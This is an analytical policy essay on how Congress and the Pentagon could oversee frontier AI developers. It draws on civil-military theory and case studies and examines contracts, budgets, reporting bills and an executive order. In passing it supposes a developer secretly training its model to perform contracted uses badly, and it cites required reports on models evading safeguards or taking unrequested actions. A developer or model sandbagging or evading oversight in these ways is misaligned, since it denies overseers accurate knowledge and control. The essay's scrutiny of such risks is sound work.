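A treasury that owned part of an AI developer would mainly care about the value of its shares. Congress could give a fund other goals and require it to publish its votes, so that a president could not change its purpose on his own. A defence ministry's interests would conflict much more, because it would also be the company's customer. It would want low prices and few limits on use, but as an owner it would gain when the company charged more, and it would have a reason to prefer that company's model to a better one from a rival.

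The Defense Department has some experience as an investor, mostly in mining and materials. Besides its stake in MP Materials, it agreed to take 10% of the exploration company Trilogy Metals for $35.6 million. AI developers would be more awkward to own because they already brief the department on the risks of their future models. If it held shares in a listed developer, it could trade with knowledge that other investors lacked. Trump raised a similar concern about Nvidia, telling CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems, which CBS News says included possible insider trading charges.

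With a large voting stake, the Pentagon could also have settled its dispute with Anthropic by voting for directors who would accept "any lawful use". The company would then have dropped its limits, and there would have been no designation for a court to review. If a fund that answered to Congress had held the stake instead, it could have voted to keep the limits.

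## Is civilian control of an army a usable model for a company?

A government can dismiss its generals, and it would have the same power over an AI developer's directors if it could vote them out. The basic problem also looks much the same. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver, who says a country needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Most people would probably want the same of a company that sells AI to that military. But armies obey for particular reasons, which may not apply to a company. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) and Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) have shaped the debate about those reasons.

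### Huntington and the professional officer

Huntington described two ways to control officers. Under subjective control, civilians make the army resemble themselves, by filling it with people who share their values or by giving some civilian group power over it. Huntington worried that because civilians disagree, every party or institution would try to make the army its own. He preferred objective control, in which civilians decide when and why to fight, while officers run operations with little interference. In return, officers stay "politically sterile and neutral", as Risa Brooks quotes him in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). He thought such officers would serve any legitimate government and would also fight better.

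Huntington (1956) argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* that the US Constitution obstructs civilian control because it divides authority over the armed forces between the president and Congress.

Brooks finds that Huntington's ideal still shapes how American officers see their job, but makes military operations harder for civilians to oversee. During President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pushed for more troops. He later explained that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that, as a "technician", he had needed the troops to meet his objectives. Brooks thinks McChrystal saw his role too narrowly, since the number of troops was also a political question. Canada has done without objective control. According to Kasurak's *Huntington in Canada* (2020), its forces have argued for it since 1963, but politicians have mostly paid little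 attention.

For an AI developer, objective control would mean leaving the engineering to the company and every decision about use to the government. Hegseth wanted roughly this division. It fails when an engineering choice also determines what the model can be used for, such as training it to refuse certain tasks. Unlike military officers, AI engineers also have no oath, common code or career that depends on one employer. Subjective control is more obviously applicable to a company, and would mean putting the public's representatives inside it, as Senator Sanders's bill would. Huntington's worry about which civilians would be in charge applies there too.

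### Feaver and the officer who calculates

Feaver treats civilians as the principal and the military as an agent whose preferences may differ from theirs. He says officers are "working" when they do what civilians want and "shirking" when they do anything else, even if they are busy. *Agency Theory*, an essay that explains his model and applies it to Africa, gives the example of officers who exaggerate the cost of a mission they dislike. An army can also shirk while following every order, if it weakens civilian authority in the long run or in effect chooses which questions civilians get to decide. An AI developer could shirk in this way without breaking a contract, for example by helping to write the tests that the government uses to judge its models.

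In a simplified form of Feaver's account, the agent complies when:

p × c > g

- *p* is the chance that the principal discovers what the agent did.
- *c* is the penalty the agent expects after discovery, allowing for the chance that the principal decides not to punish.
- *g* is what the agent gains by following its own preference instead of the principal's.

Suppose a contractor could save $10 million by skipping safety tests and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. To deter it, the penalty it expects if caught has to exceed $100 million. If the contractor believes the ministry would punish it only half the time it is caught, the official penalty has to exceed $200 million.

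That allowance for mercy or weakness is Feaver's main addition to the economic theory he borrowed, which generally assumes that a principal punishes every offence it finds. Attempts to punish armies have sometimes provoked coups, and even where a coup is unthinkable, punishment can be politically damaging. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two American generals whose resistance was plain to see but who were treated differently. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell helped to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and kept his job.

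Civilians can change all three quantities. To raise *p*, they can order audits, hold hearings and demand reports, or rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to report problems. To raise *c*, they can cut budgets, supervise more closely, force officers to retire at a lower rank or put them on trial. To lower *g*, they can promote officers who share their goals. Huntington's professional ethic also lowers *g*, since an officer who would feel dishonoured by disobedience gains less from it. Feaver accepts that honour matters, so the two theories are partly compatible.

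The American record seems to favour Feaver. Huntington expected that the United States would have to become a more conservative society to get through the Cold War, but it became more liberal. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* recounts Feaver's finding that civilians habitually intruded into military matters then, against Huntington's advice, and the country still prevailed. This counts against Huntington's forecast more than against his belief that professional pride makes officers obey.

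Better monitoring may also change how the agent behaves before it receives an order. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that when technology lets a president watch operations closely, commanders who see they are losing autonomy bargain more over the resources he will commit. A developer that expected the government to inspect all its work would have a similar reason to bargain harder before signing a contract.

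### Spain after 1977

Feaver limited his theory to countries whose soldiers accept that civilians may punish them. Spain did not clearly meet that condition in 1977. Its military had helped Francisco Franco win the civil war and remained loyal to the principles of his dictatorship, according to Olivas Osuna's *Civilian Control of the Military in Portugal and Spain*.

Spain brought its armed forces under civilian control gradually. In 1977 the government merged the separate army, navy and air force ministries into one defence ministry, but put a general in charge. A civilian took over in 1979. In February 1981 armed officers stormed parliament and held its members overnight, but the coup collapsed after the king opposed it. A military court gave some of the plotters fairly light sentences, which the civilian Supreme Court lengthened in 1983. By then Narcís Serra was defence minister. A 1984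 law clearly placed the military chiefs under the minister, and another in 1989 set new rules for officers' careers and promotions.

In *The Military Transition*, Serra draws a general model from this experience. He recommends taking away the military's autonomy in steps, starting with a civilian-led ministry and a law that states who answers to whom. He considers control of money the most effective tool, and wants the minister to control the current budget and future spending.

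The order makes sense in Feaver's terms. A single ministry helps civilians see what the forces are doing, so they are more likely to detect disobedience. Control of budgets and promotions then gives them penalties they can use every year without a trial or a public confrontation. Spain also gave its forces new missions and joined NATO, which probably reduced what officers hoped to gain from domestic politics. If the government had started by purging officers, it would have threatened people it couldn't yet supervise, and the attempted coup of 1981 suggests they might have revolted.

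Spain's military kept obeying civilian governments even though some bad feeling remained. The Arab Reform Initiative's *The democratic consolidation of the military administration* describes Spanish civil–military relations as still difficult and marked by the dictatorship. This fits Feaver's view that an agent can obey without sharing the principal's values. But Spain also joined the European Community in 1986 and grew richer, so the obedience can't be credited to the reforms alone.

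A government that tried to apply Spain's reforms to an AI developer would have two problems. The Spanish reforms took about 12 years, while developers replace their models every few months. More importantly, a Spanish officer had no other army to join. Serra wanted to stop the military from being an autonomous institution that negotiates its position with the government, but a private company negotiates its position whenever it signs a contract, which is generally considered proper.

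### An army and a developer compared

| | Army | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful orders | Must obey them, and refuse unlawful ones | Must obey the law and its contracts, and may refuse other work |
| Observation | Civilians can inspect units, records and bases | The ministry can test a model but sees little of how the company built it |
| Replacing leaders | The president can remove commanders | Directors and shareholders choose managers |
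| Punishment | Lost rank, dismissal or court-martial | Lost contracts, fines or exclusion |
| Other customers | None | The public, businesses and other governments |
| Shareholders | None | Directors owe duties to the company and its owners |
| Constitutional rights | Military law restricts soldiers' speech | Strong protection for speech and property |

Under the usual rule, as described in *What game theory says about a MAGA military* (Greuel, 2024), the military follows all lawful orders and no unlawful ones. An "any lawful use" contract term resembles the first half of that rule, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to refuse an unlawful use. Greuel is most concerned about orders that are not obviously illegal but undermine democratic norms. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance was aimed at a similar gap.

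*Agency Theory* quotes Feaver's view that "civilians have the right to be wrong". A soldier who thinks an order is foolish may argue strenuously against it but must then carry it out. This is a good rule for people who have joined the forces, but it doesn't settle whether a company has to accept the work in the first place. Once a company has signed a contract, its position is much closer to the soldier's. Anthropic openly refused to sign a contract allowing all lawful uses of Claude. If it had signed and then secretly trained Claude to do some of them badly, that would have been shirking in exactly Feaver's sense.

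Other customers reduce the government's leverage on both sides of the condition. An officer who loses his commission loses his career, but a developer that loses the Pentagon's business can keep selling to everyone else, so *c* is smaller. The gain from refusing can also be larger, because refusal may please customers and keep skilled staff from leaving. Shareholders may push the company to comply because they want the military's money, or to refuse because they worry that military work will cost the company more elsewhere than it brings in.

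Disagreement between the president and Congress may help a company more than it helps an army. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested the common belief that an agent gains freedom when its principals are divided. The US Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft, a move expected to save $4.2 billion, and President Obama supported it. Congress forbade the retirement in successive defence bills. It won because it controlled the money and because its ban was specific, immediate, lasting and enforceable. The Air Force had no other buyer for its services, whereas Anthropic could still sell to civilian agencies.

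Constitutional rights make the biggest difference to punishment. An American officer who publicly uses contemptuous words about the president commits an offence under military law, whereas the California court treated Amodei's public refusal as protected speech. Feaver thinks civilian control depends on the military's willingness to accept punishment, but a company can sue instead, as Anthropic did. These rights make a developer harder to discipline than a general, but they also protect critics when a government mistakes dissent for a threat.

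An army's habits of obedience could be harmful in a company. If Forethought is right about coups, a developer that obeyed the president with the reliability expected of an army would remove one of the remaining places where someone could refuse an order.

These differences suggest five questions to ask of any mechanism borrowed from civilian control of the military:

1. Can someone who answers to voters find out what the company did without relying on the company's word?
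2. Would the penalty still outweigh the company's gain, given its other customers and investors?
3. Can the government afford to impose the penalty, or would it lose something it needs?
4. Would the mechanism survive a legal challenge based on the company's rights?
5. Can anyone outside the chain of command stop an official from using it to punish critics or take power?

### A closer case: armed contractors

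Private military companies are a better comparison than armies in some ways, because they have owners, other clients and legal rights. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, which the US State Department had hired to protect its staff in Iraq, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad. According to a column in Townhall (2008), they had driven there after a report of a car bomb near another Blackwater team and had blocked the traffic. US prosecutors charged them over 14 deaths. Human Rights First's *Nisoor Square Anniversary Reminder of Need to Close Accountability Gap* puts the toll at 17 dead and 24 wounded, and says Iraqi and US military officials considered the shootings unjustified.

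The killings quickly became widely known, so *p* was close to one, but it was hard to find a court that could punish anyone. Iraqi courts generally needed permission from the contractors' own country to try them. In 1997 an advisory committee warned the US Congress of "significant jurisdictional gaps", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *1997 Report of the Overseas Jurisdiction Advisory Committee*. Congress responded in 2000 with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which let federal courts try Defense Department contractors for crimes abroad. In 2004 Congress extended the law to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported a Defense Department mission, as Inkstick's *Could Outrages Over Blackwater Prompt Congress to Act* explains. Blackwater's guards worked for diplomats, so their lawyers argued that the law didn't cover them.

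Courts-martial were not much help either. Congress extended military law to more contractors in 2006, but as of mid-March 2007 the Pentagon still had no guidance on using the new power, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Sees Gap in Jurisdiction Over Military Contractors*. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2009) lists the criminal statutes that applied abroad. In another report, the service said prosecutors would probably prefer those statutes because trying civilians under military law raised constitutional doubts. It also warned that some State Department contractors might be outside the jurisdiction of any US court.

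The Bush administration at first claimed it had no authority to prosecute the guards, according to Human Rights First's *3 Years After Blackwater Massacre in Iraq, Contractors Still Lack Accountability*. The Justice Department still charged five of them in December 2008, and a sixth pleaded guilty. In February 2009 a judge called the defence's arguments "rather strong", as quoted in HuffPost, but let the case proceed. He dismissed it at the end of that year because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards had to make to keep their jobs. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and a jury convicted four guards in 2014. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

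The case repaired part of the law. In 2017 the appeals court accepted that the 2000 act could cover these State Department guards because their work had supported the military's mission, but prosecutors still have to prove that link for each contractor. Brickell's *Filling the Criminal Liability Gap for Private Military Contractors Abroad* examines a simpler remedy, the 2010 Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act bill. A federal commission on wartime contracting strengthened the argument for it, and Human Rights First's *Wartime Contracting Report Makes Clear Case for Reforms* urged Congress to pass the 2011 version, but Congress passed neither bill. Human Rights First also complained in 2010 that the United States had never set up a mechanism to compensate victims.

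The international response was the Montreux Document, which 17 states, including the United States and Iraq, endorsed in September 2008. It restates their existing legal duties and recommends good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it and making sure someone has jurisdiction over its staff. It separates the responsibilities of the state that hires a company, the state where it works and the state where it is based. This is useful because each can otherwise blame the others. But it isn't legally binding, and it creates no court or inspectors.

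The US government continued to depend on the contractors. In 2010 the State Department planned to increase its security contractors in Iraq from 2,700 to 7,000 as troops left, according to Human Rights First's *State of Affairs*. In 2011 the Pentagon official Ashton Carter said, "We are simply not going to go to war without contractors" (quoted in Fahn and Hadjer 2014). Blackwater lost its main contract in Baghdad, but it changed its name and won other government work.

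Contractors therefore do badly on the third question, even though their misconduct is much easier to see than an AI developer's. Nisour Square had survivors and witnesses, while people whom an AI model wrongly flags for surveillance may never find out. The most promising remedy was contractual. In 2013 the State Department said it expected to require bidders for its main protection contract to be members of a new oversight association that grew out of the Montreux process. A defence ministry could set similar conditions for AI developers if it had enough suppliers to turn one away.

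## Can legislators and the public see the money and the terms?

In Feaver's account, a penalty deters an agent only if the principal is likely to discover what the agent did. Legislatures learn much of what they know about their armed forces through the budget process, because officials who need new funds every year have to explain how they spent the last ones. An AI developer that sells to the military also takes public money, so Congress can ask it similar questions. How much Congress learns depends on which law provides the money and what kind of agreement the company signs.

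### The annual bills and the audit

Congress decides on defence money in two steps. The annual authorisation act sets policy and approves programmes but provides almost no money, and an appropriation act then lets the department spend. The appropriations committees review the department's request programme by programme and publish tables showing the amount for each. Officials who want to move a large sum between programmes normally ask the committees first, and seldom defy them because they will need the same members' votes next year. The department must also generally commit research funds within two years and procurement funds within three, before they expire, so a programme that displeases Congress eventually runs out of money.

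Congress puts some of the tables, along with other details of classified programmes, in secret annexes that members can read in a secure room but can't quote in public. Many members have no cleared staff to help them interpret the annexes. Secrecy is reasonable for a spy satellite, whose existence may itself be secret, but it is much less suitable for a general rule about how the military may use AI, because voters can't judge their representatives on a rule they have never seen.

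The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checks the spending afterwards. It can examine the Defense Department's records and publish what it finds, but it can't punish anyone. The records are often poor, and the department failed its annual financial audit every year from 2018 to 2025.

The auditor's independence is also in doubt. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to run the GAO for 15 years. Ueland's boss, Russell Vought, once said the GAO "shouldn't exist". A Senate committee approved the nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Republicans hope to confirm him before they lose the Senate in January. Two former heads of the GAO objected that the administration had bypassed the commission of legislators that is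 supposed to draw up a list of candidates. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* describes an earlier hearing at which Senator Gary Peters accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with audits and Ueland promised to be impartial. If the Senate confirms him, the new Congress will still be able to request audits of AI contracts, but it may trust the results less.

### Reconciliation

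The administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027. It wanted nearly a quarter of this, $350 billion, to come through reconciliation, which lets Congress pass spending by simple majority outside the annual appropriations. According to MeriTalk, the package included $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomous systems, mostly for drones and government-owned AI infrastructure.

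Reconciliation weakens Congress's control. The Senate minority can't block the bill, so it has little power to demand conditions. The armed services committees write the defence part, and the appropriators who know the accounts best have no formal role. Reconciliation laws also tend to provide large sums for broad purposes and let the department spend them over several years. Republicans used reconciliation to approve roughly $150 billion for defence in 2025, and the department has until September 2029 to commit that money. Legislators who dislike how it spends some of the money can't simply withhold the rest.

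Appropriators in both chambers objected, although their own party controlled the White House. The House committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that purchases the military makes every year belong in the annual bill. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the request back into regular appropriations. The appropriators were also defending their own power, but Congress needs that power to refuse money.

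The Golden Dome missile defence programme shows how much money can bypass the annual appropriations bill. The administration requested $400 million for it in regular appropriations and $17.12 billion through reconciliation. If Congress had accepted this split, appropriators could have cut all the funding they controlled and the programme would still have kept almost 98% of its money. The Senate bill instead provides $9.4 billion through regular appropriations, and appropriators can reconsider the programme next year.

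The Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it the flexibility to make large, one-time investments. Builders of data centres and factories do need some assurance that funding will continue. But annual appropriations can also provide that assurance, and the Senate bill includes $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts.

From 3 January, a reconciliation bill will need Democratic votes in both chambers. Reconciliation is therefore mainly a danger when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, which is also when the president's allies are least likely to investigate how he spends the money.

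### Other transaction agreements

The Defense Department signs many of its AI deals as other transaction agreements, which the law defines mostly as agreements that are neither procurement contracts nor grants. Section 4021 of Title 10 of the US Code allows them for research, and section 4022 allows them for prototypes that would make the armed forces more effective. To use section 4022, the department generally has to involve a company that does little traditional defence work, or get the private side to pay at least a third of the cost. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can then award a much larger production contract without another competition.

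Most of the ordinary procurement rules don't apply to these agreements. The company need not follow the government's cost-accounting standards or certify its cost data, and the two sides negotiate terms, such as those on patents and disputes, that a normal contract would cover with standard clauses. This helps a software company, which might otherwise have to rebuild its accounts for a customer that brings in less than 1% of its revenue. The ordinary rules also kept some useful suppliers away from defence work. In April 2025 Trump ordered the department to give these agreements a "general preference", according to Akin's *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions And Spurring Innovation In The Defense Industrial Base* (2025).

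But auditors also need cost data to tell whether a price is fair. Under section 4022, a prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the GAO examine the company's records. The requirement doesn't cover a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement giving the government audit access, and a senior contracting official can waive it in the public interest after notifying Congress. The GAO also loses the right three years after the final payment. The exception for newcomers helps to attract them, but the companies it exempts may be the ones the government knows least about. The GAO can still examine the department's side of any deal.

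Critics often say that these agreements are missing from USAspending, the government's public spending website. This has largely been true of prototype agreements, although the site shows some research agreements that the government classes as financial assistance. Anyone who searches only USAspending could therefore wrongly conclude that a developer has little defence business. The department reports prototype agreements to a separate procurement database, where a persistent searcher can find the company, the date and the sums committed, usually after a 90-day delay. In 2025 Senators Joni Ernst and Gary Peters proposed the Stop Secret Spending Act, which would put the missing agreements on USAspending.

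The amounts in the database don't reveal much about the terms. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but the law on other transactions allows the department to withhold a company's proposal, business plan and technical information for five years, by which time an AI model is long obsolete.

### What outsiders can learn about OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's 2025 award is a good test because more of its paperwork is public than for any comparable deal. The Pentagon listed it as a prototype agreement in its daily contract notices in June, a month before the joint announcement of all four awards. The department initially committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling.

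| | Can learn | May not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | The ceiling, the general purpose and, after a delay, the sums committed; censored contract pages, after a lawsuit | Most of the later terms, and how the military uses the models |
| Legislator | The same, plus classified briefings and the full text if the department provides it or a committee subpoenas it | Anything the department leaves out of a briefing and no committee thinks to request |
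| Auditor | The department's records of payments, tests and approvals; OpenAI's records if the agreement includes the audit clause | OpenAI's records, if an exception or waiver applies |

A member of Congress in the minority often has access closer to a citizen's than to an auditor's, because committees issue subpoenas and the majority controls the committees. The department also did not have to warn Congress before it signed, since in recent years it has had to give the defence committees advance notice only of prototype agreements above $500 million.

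The public learned more about the terms after The Intercept sued and, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages on the four 2025 agreements and later amendments. The pages describe something closer to a partnership than to the technology purchases the Pentagon had presented. The companies could receive briefings on military operations, threats and plans for adopting AI, and in return they would comment on the department's AI strategy. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. An amendment of 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The developers may therefore know more about the Pentagon's plans for AI than most members of Congress do.

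The government blacked out much of what a legislator would want to see, including the descriptions of products and services that later amendments added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The pages on Google and xAI contain no such section, but those companies may have accepted something similar in their agreements for classified networks, which The Intercept had not yet received.

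A dispute over the phrase "minimal refusal rates" shows how hard it is to establish even what a contract requires. One of the released documents uses the phrase to describe "OpenAI Mission Models", which are models for national security work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document is a version of the agreement numbered P00003. A separate page that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

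OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman Nate Evans said the document seems to be an early draft from the Pentagon, which removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked for executed documents only, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer told The Intercept that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

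OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Negotiators exchange many drafts, and OpenAI would be reckless to deny a term that a court might soon make public. The Intercept has a quarrel with OpenAI, which it is suing over copyright, but the documents came from the government. The lawyer's first answer is still some evidence against OpenAI's explanation. The next version of the contract doesn't settle the matter, because the government blacked out everything under the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". If the government's own lawyer needed several days to work out which version was in force, a congressional aide with no access to the files would probably have had a harder time.

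The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes it to mean few or no safeguards, but it could mean only that the model answers military questions that a consumer model refuses. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, and a military model that refused every question about targets would be of little use to a targeting staff. Which refusals would remain matters much more than the overall rate. A model that answers questions about targets but refuses to help profile political opponents could have a very low refusal rate and still provide some of the protection that Forethought wants from law-following AI.

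OpenAI says its signed agreement repeats its published limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and also bars high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the published wording as allowing whatever the government considers legal. The department could largely resolve the disagreement by releasing the clauses on permitted uses, which reveal no target, source or technical secret.

### A bill that would make companies report

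In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights, how they protect the weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or taken unrequested actions.

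The deadlines are short by the standards of defence procurement:

- at least every 90 days, a company certifies that the information it has given is still accurate and complete;
- within 72 hours of discovering a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, it reports the incident;
- within seven days of discovering that a vulnerability or worrying model behaviour is material, it reports that too.

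A quarterly certificate suits AI products much better than an annual report. It also gives the company a reason to be careful, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. But the seven-day period begins only when the company finds that a problem is material, and a developer that feared losing its contract could take a long time to reach that conclusion.

All of these reports would go to the Pentagon. Legislators would see them only if the Pentagon shared them or another law required it to. Gillibrand presents the bill as a response to the lack of "commonsense guardrails", while Banks emphasises spies and the theft of technology. The reporting duties are closer to Banks's concern. They would help the Pentagon watch its suppliers, but would not require it to report its own use of a model for surveillance.

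The $100 million threshold may also cover fewer developers than it appears to. If the final rules counted money committed instead of an agreement's ceiling, a developer whose award began with as little committed money as OpenAI's could stay below the threshold for years. A developer that sells through a prime contractor, as Anthropic did through Palantir, might also be exempt unless the rules cover subcontractors.

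### Executive Order 14438

Congress can also question the companies directly. On 20 November, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which makes this harder. Federal contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work for, or communications with, the executive branch. They must then withhold any communications that either considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey and barring them from future work. About 100,000 companies hold federal contracts, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026).

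The White House gives three main reasons for the order. It accuses some members of Congress of "harassing private companies" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*). It also argues in the order that agencies will be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors" if they can't count on confidentiality (FedScoop, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). Finally, it wants to avoid duplicate lawsuits over the same request. The confidentiality argument has some merit, because a contractor may hold papers that reveal advice to the president and has no good way to judge whether they are privileged. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege against Congress.

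A narrower order could have protected those papers. This one requires companies to report every relevant request, even if it seeks nothing privileged, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) points out. The White House would therefore learn what investigators are asking before the investigators get an answer. The order also sets no deadline for officials to complete their review, and lawyers at Snell & Wilmer warn in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* that companies may simply wait. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter find it unclear whether the order covers informal questions, requests from the GAO, and company discussions with the government about policy or export licences.

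That uncertainty could matter a great deal for AI developers. If a committee asked OpenAI how it tests its models, the question could concern its general business or its work for the Pentagon, because the same model serves both. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) advises large companies with only some federal work not to assume they are exempt. The order doesn't mention existing protections for contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, noted that whistleblower law doesn't protect a company that loses its contract for answering Congress.

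The order doesn't change the law of subpoenas. Congress can compel evidence from private companies when it has a valid legislative purpose, and courts treat executive privilege as limited. An official's instruction to withhold papers therefore doesn't cancel a subpoena, although a valid claim of privilege still applies. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) adds that the order gives contractors no safe harbour from contempt of Congress and doesn't make all their government-related business records privileged. A witness who believes some answers are privileged still has to appear and say so. The administration will probably claim privilege extensively. In August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that privilege can cover some communications with "private advisers", which might include executives who advise the president on AI.

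A useful precedent dates from the 1970s, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for government letters requesting wiretaps on national security grounds. AT&T was ready to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court in Washington refused to treat either Congress's or the executive's power as absolute and pressed the two branches to negotiate. It eventually set out a procedure that let the subcommittee's staff inspect some of the documents. The result was fair to both sides, but the case ran from one Congress into the next.

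Congress's punishments are also slow. It can refer a company's executives for criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and is unlikely to charge someone for obeying the president. Executives might still worry about the next administration, because prosecutors have five years to bring charges. Congress can also go to civil court. The Senate's statute for doing so covers private companies but generally excludes executive officials, so in this respect contractors are easier to compel than the officials who hired them. An agency, however, can stop giving a company work within days. Anthropic's experience makes that threat believable, and most companies will probably prefer to risk a slow fight with Congress.

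The order may not survive in court. It rests mainly on a procurement law that lets the president promote economy and efficiency in federal contracting. Courts have required a reasonably close link between such orders and those goals, and in 2021 and 2022 several blocked President Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors, which relied on the same law. Keeping information from Congress has less to do with efficient purchasing than keeping workers healthy does. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* warns that courts are more likely to see a separation-of-powers problem when a president relies on his constitutional powers instead. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* reports that commentators expect challenges on both grounds and on contractors' free speech. Nobody appears to have sued by early December.

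Democrats plan to test the order soon after Congress convenes on 3 January. Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House oversight committee, called it a "blatant attack" on Congress's right to investigate. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) reports that Jamie Raskin, the expected chair of the House judiciary committee, considers it plainly unlawful. The Democrats' main targets include government contracts, particularly Pentagon money for companies with links to Trump's family. Senator Richard Blumenthal has already written to contractors on the new White House ballroom. AI developers are less obvious targets, but Oracle, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, is already answering questions. Its executives testified in November about health records for veterans, and its co-founder Larry Ellison is due to testify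 on 10 December.

Congress could also legislate. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could narrow the procurement law, and that it once passed a provision to head off an order on contractors' political donations. Trump would presumably veto a separate bill, but he would find it harder to veto a spending bill he wanted that included the same measure. Co-Equal, a group that supports congressional oversight, records that Trump's first administration used non-disclosure agreements and lawsuits, often successfully, to keep companies from informing Congress. Democrats therefore have good reason to settle the question in law rather than leave it to a judge.

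### Chile's copper law

Chile had an extreme version of the problem that reconciliation creates. From 1958 a secret law gave the armed forces a share of the country's copper revenue to buy weapons. Under the version the dictator Augusto Pinochet left behind, the state copper company, Codelco, handed over 10% of its export earnings, with a guaranteed minimum. Elected ministers had some say in the purchases, but Congress didn't vote on the money. When copper prices rose in the 2000s, the military's income rose too, whether or not Chile faced a greater threat.

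Secrecy also made theft easier. In 2015 journalists revealed that army officers had used false invoices to steal from the copper fund. Chile published the text of the law the next year and repealed it in 2019. Money for weapons now goes through the national budget, with a multi-year fund so that the forces can still plan long purchases. Congress gained more control over how much the forces spend than over what they buy, because the details of purchases remain largely confidential.

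The reform can't apply directly to an AI developer, because a developer gets most of its income from customers and investors, and making it depend on appropriations would amount to nationalisation. The idea works better for the government's side of the deal. American law already makes agencies pay most of the money they receive into the Treasury, and they need an appropriation to spend it. If the Pentagon took a stake in OpenAI and Congress let the department keep the dividends, it would have an income much like the one Chile abolished.

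Gifts are a more immediate problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their models for $1. Refusing funds gives a legislature little control over a product that costs almost nothing, and the agency may depend on the product by the time the price rises. Congress could close this gap fairly easily by requiring agencies to report the market value of any AI they receive free or at a steep discount.

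### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has overseen a secret, expensive and hard-to-understand technology before, when it dealt with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The civilian commission that ran the nuclear programme had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department the same duty for its nuclear work. The committee had its own staff with security clearances and, unusually for a joint committee, could send bills to both chambers.

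A committee can subpoena a document only if it knows the document exists. The standing duty to inform solved this problem by requiring officials to volunteer what mattered, so legislators didn't have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit to learn that a programme had changed.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became too close to the nuclear programme it supervised. Its chairman in the early 1950s, Brien McMahon, strongly supported building the hydrogen bomb, and the committee promoted civilian nuclear power for decades. Members who had spent years mastering the subject mostly wanted the programme to grow, and few outsiders knew enough to argue with them. By the 1970s critics thought the committee was protecting the industry. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

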